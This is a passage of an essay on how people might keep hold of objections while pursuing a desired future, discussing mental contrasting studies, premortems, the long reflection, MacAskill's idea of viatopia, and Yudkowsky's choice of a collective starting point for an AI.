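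The woman can still defeat the procedure by choosing which documents to hand over. Her friend may be too kind to say no, or may have private reasons for wanting her to stay in town. The list also would not protect her from a siren world. And if she no longer cares much about her father, she may read "not answered" and sign the contract anyway. The list can then show that she has changed, but only a binding commitment like Ulysses's would stop her.

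### Picturing obstacles and imagining failure

Psychologists have tested simpler exercises that make people think about the obstacles to a future they want. In one, called mental contrasting, a person first pictures that future and then the obstacles to it in their present life. Gabriele Oettingen developed the theory behind it and later ran the experiments on daydreams about shoes and shares.

Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001), in *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting*, tested the theory in four experiments, at least one of them outside the laboratory. Participants named a future they wanted, or the researchers supplied one, and everyone listed good things about that future and obstacles to it. The researchers then asked some people to think in detail about both, some only about the future, and some only about the obstacles. Since everyone had already listed the obstacles, any difference between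 the groups had to come from how they then thought about them. The researchers also measured how likely people thought they were to succeed, before and after the exercise, to check that it wasn't just making them more or less hopeful.

The theory predicts that people who contrast will commit strongly if they expect to succeed and give up if they expect to fail, while people who only daydream or only brood will stay moderately committed whatever they expect. Oettingen and her co-authors report that all four experiments supported this.

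The mental contrasting studies measured commitment through people's plans, how disappointed they expected to be if they failed, how energetic they felt, how soon they acted, and how much effort and skill independent raters saw in what they did. None of these measures shows whether somebody kept an objection. The exercise also deals with obstacles to getting the future, rather than reasons against wanting it. If the woman treats her father's illness as an obstacle to moving to the farmhouse, and thinks she can find a way round it, mental contrasting should make her more determined to move. It would help her let go only if she thought the move was unlikely to succeed.

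A premortem comes closer to what she needs. Before a group carries out a plan, its members imagine that the plan has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method, partly because people find it easier to criticise a plan when the exercise requires it. The woman would imagine that two years have passed and she bitterly regrets the farmhouse, then explain what went wrong, probably mentioning her father.

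A premortem should bring back an objection that she has stopped attending to. It is less likely to restore one she no longer feels, because she decides what counts as a failure. If she has come to care mainly about the garden, for example, she may imagine a drought. A premortem might also lower her confidence without changing how much weight she gives her father, so a trial that measured only confidence would not show whether it protects objections.

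### Aiming for somewhere to decide from

All these checks assume that someone is about to choose a future. Some philosophers think humanity should put off that choice. In a long reflection, people would first make themselves safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. *Long reflection*, an article on the EA Forum, collects estimates of how long this might take, from the "centuries (or more)" that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2020 to perhaps a million years, which his colleague William MacAskill mentioned in 2018. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a description that gives spreading to the stars as an example of a decision worth delaying.

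MacAskill now prefers a more general idea that he calls viatopia, which is any state of the world from which people would be well placed to reach an excellent future. A long reflection is one form it might take. In a passage in *peterbarnett's shortform*, he compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know that they should climb to higher ground and look around. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in February 2026, MacAskill does not aim at a particular utopia because people know too little about the best future, and errors that nobody can yet see could become permanent if today's best guesses were locked in.

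Some commenters on Armstrong's 2015 post doubted that values would ever settle. One suggested asking what process people want to go through instead of what final state they want to reach.

One objection is that viatopia, which MacAskill says should act as "our north star", is also an envisioned future that people can become attached to. Someone who loved the idea of a calm, wise civilisation deliberating for ten thousand years might stop minding that somebody would have to prevent everyone else from leaving for other star systems in the meantime, or that people who are suffering now would have to wait.

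A mistake about viatopia should be easier to correct than a mistake about utopia. A utopia that depends on one theory of the good may leave nobody with the power or the wish to object to it. People who built a viatopia badly could still notice and change course, provided it really did keep their options open. Attachment to it would also do less harm, because listening to objections would be part of what they were attached to.

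That proviso is demanding, since keeping one option open can close another. Yudkowsky faced a small version of this problem. He wanted his AI to start from what humanity as a whole would want rather than grant each person a separate wish, because people could later vote to replace a collective arrangement with an individual one, but could not recover the collective one once everyone had gone their own way. A libertarian correspondent objected that the majority might coerce people before any such vote. Yudkowsky conceded that his choice was wrong if libertarianism was correct, but made it anyway out of caution. The flexible starting point was not neutral, because it exposed some people to the coercion they objected to.

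A long period of reflection also gives people more time to lose values. If the 1 per cent risk of dropping a value in the earlier toy calculation applied to each generation, and nobody ever took the value up again, its chance of surviving 10,000 years, or about 333 generations, would be about 3.5 per cent. If ten communities reflected separately, the chance that at least one kept it would be about 30 per cent, and the others could learn from that community what they had lost. They might not want it back, but people who still held the value could argue for it, which nobody could do in a single civilisation that had forgotten it.
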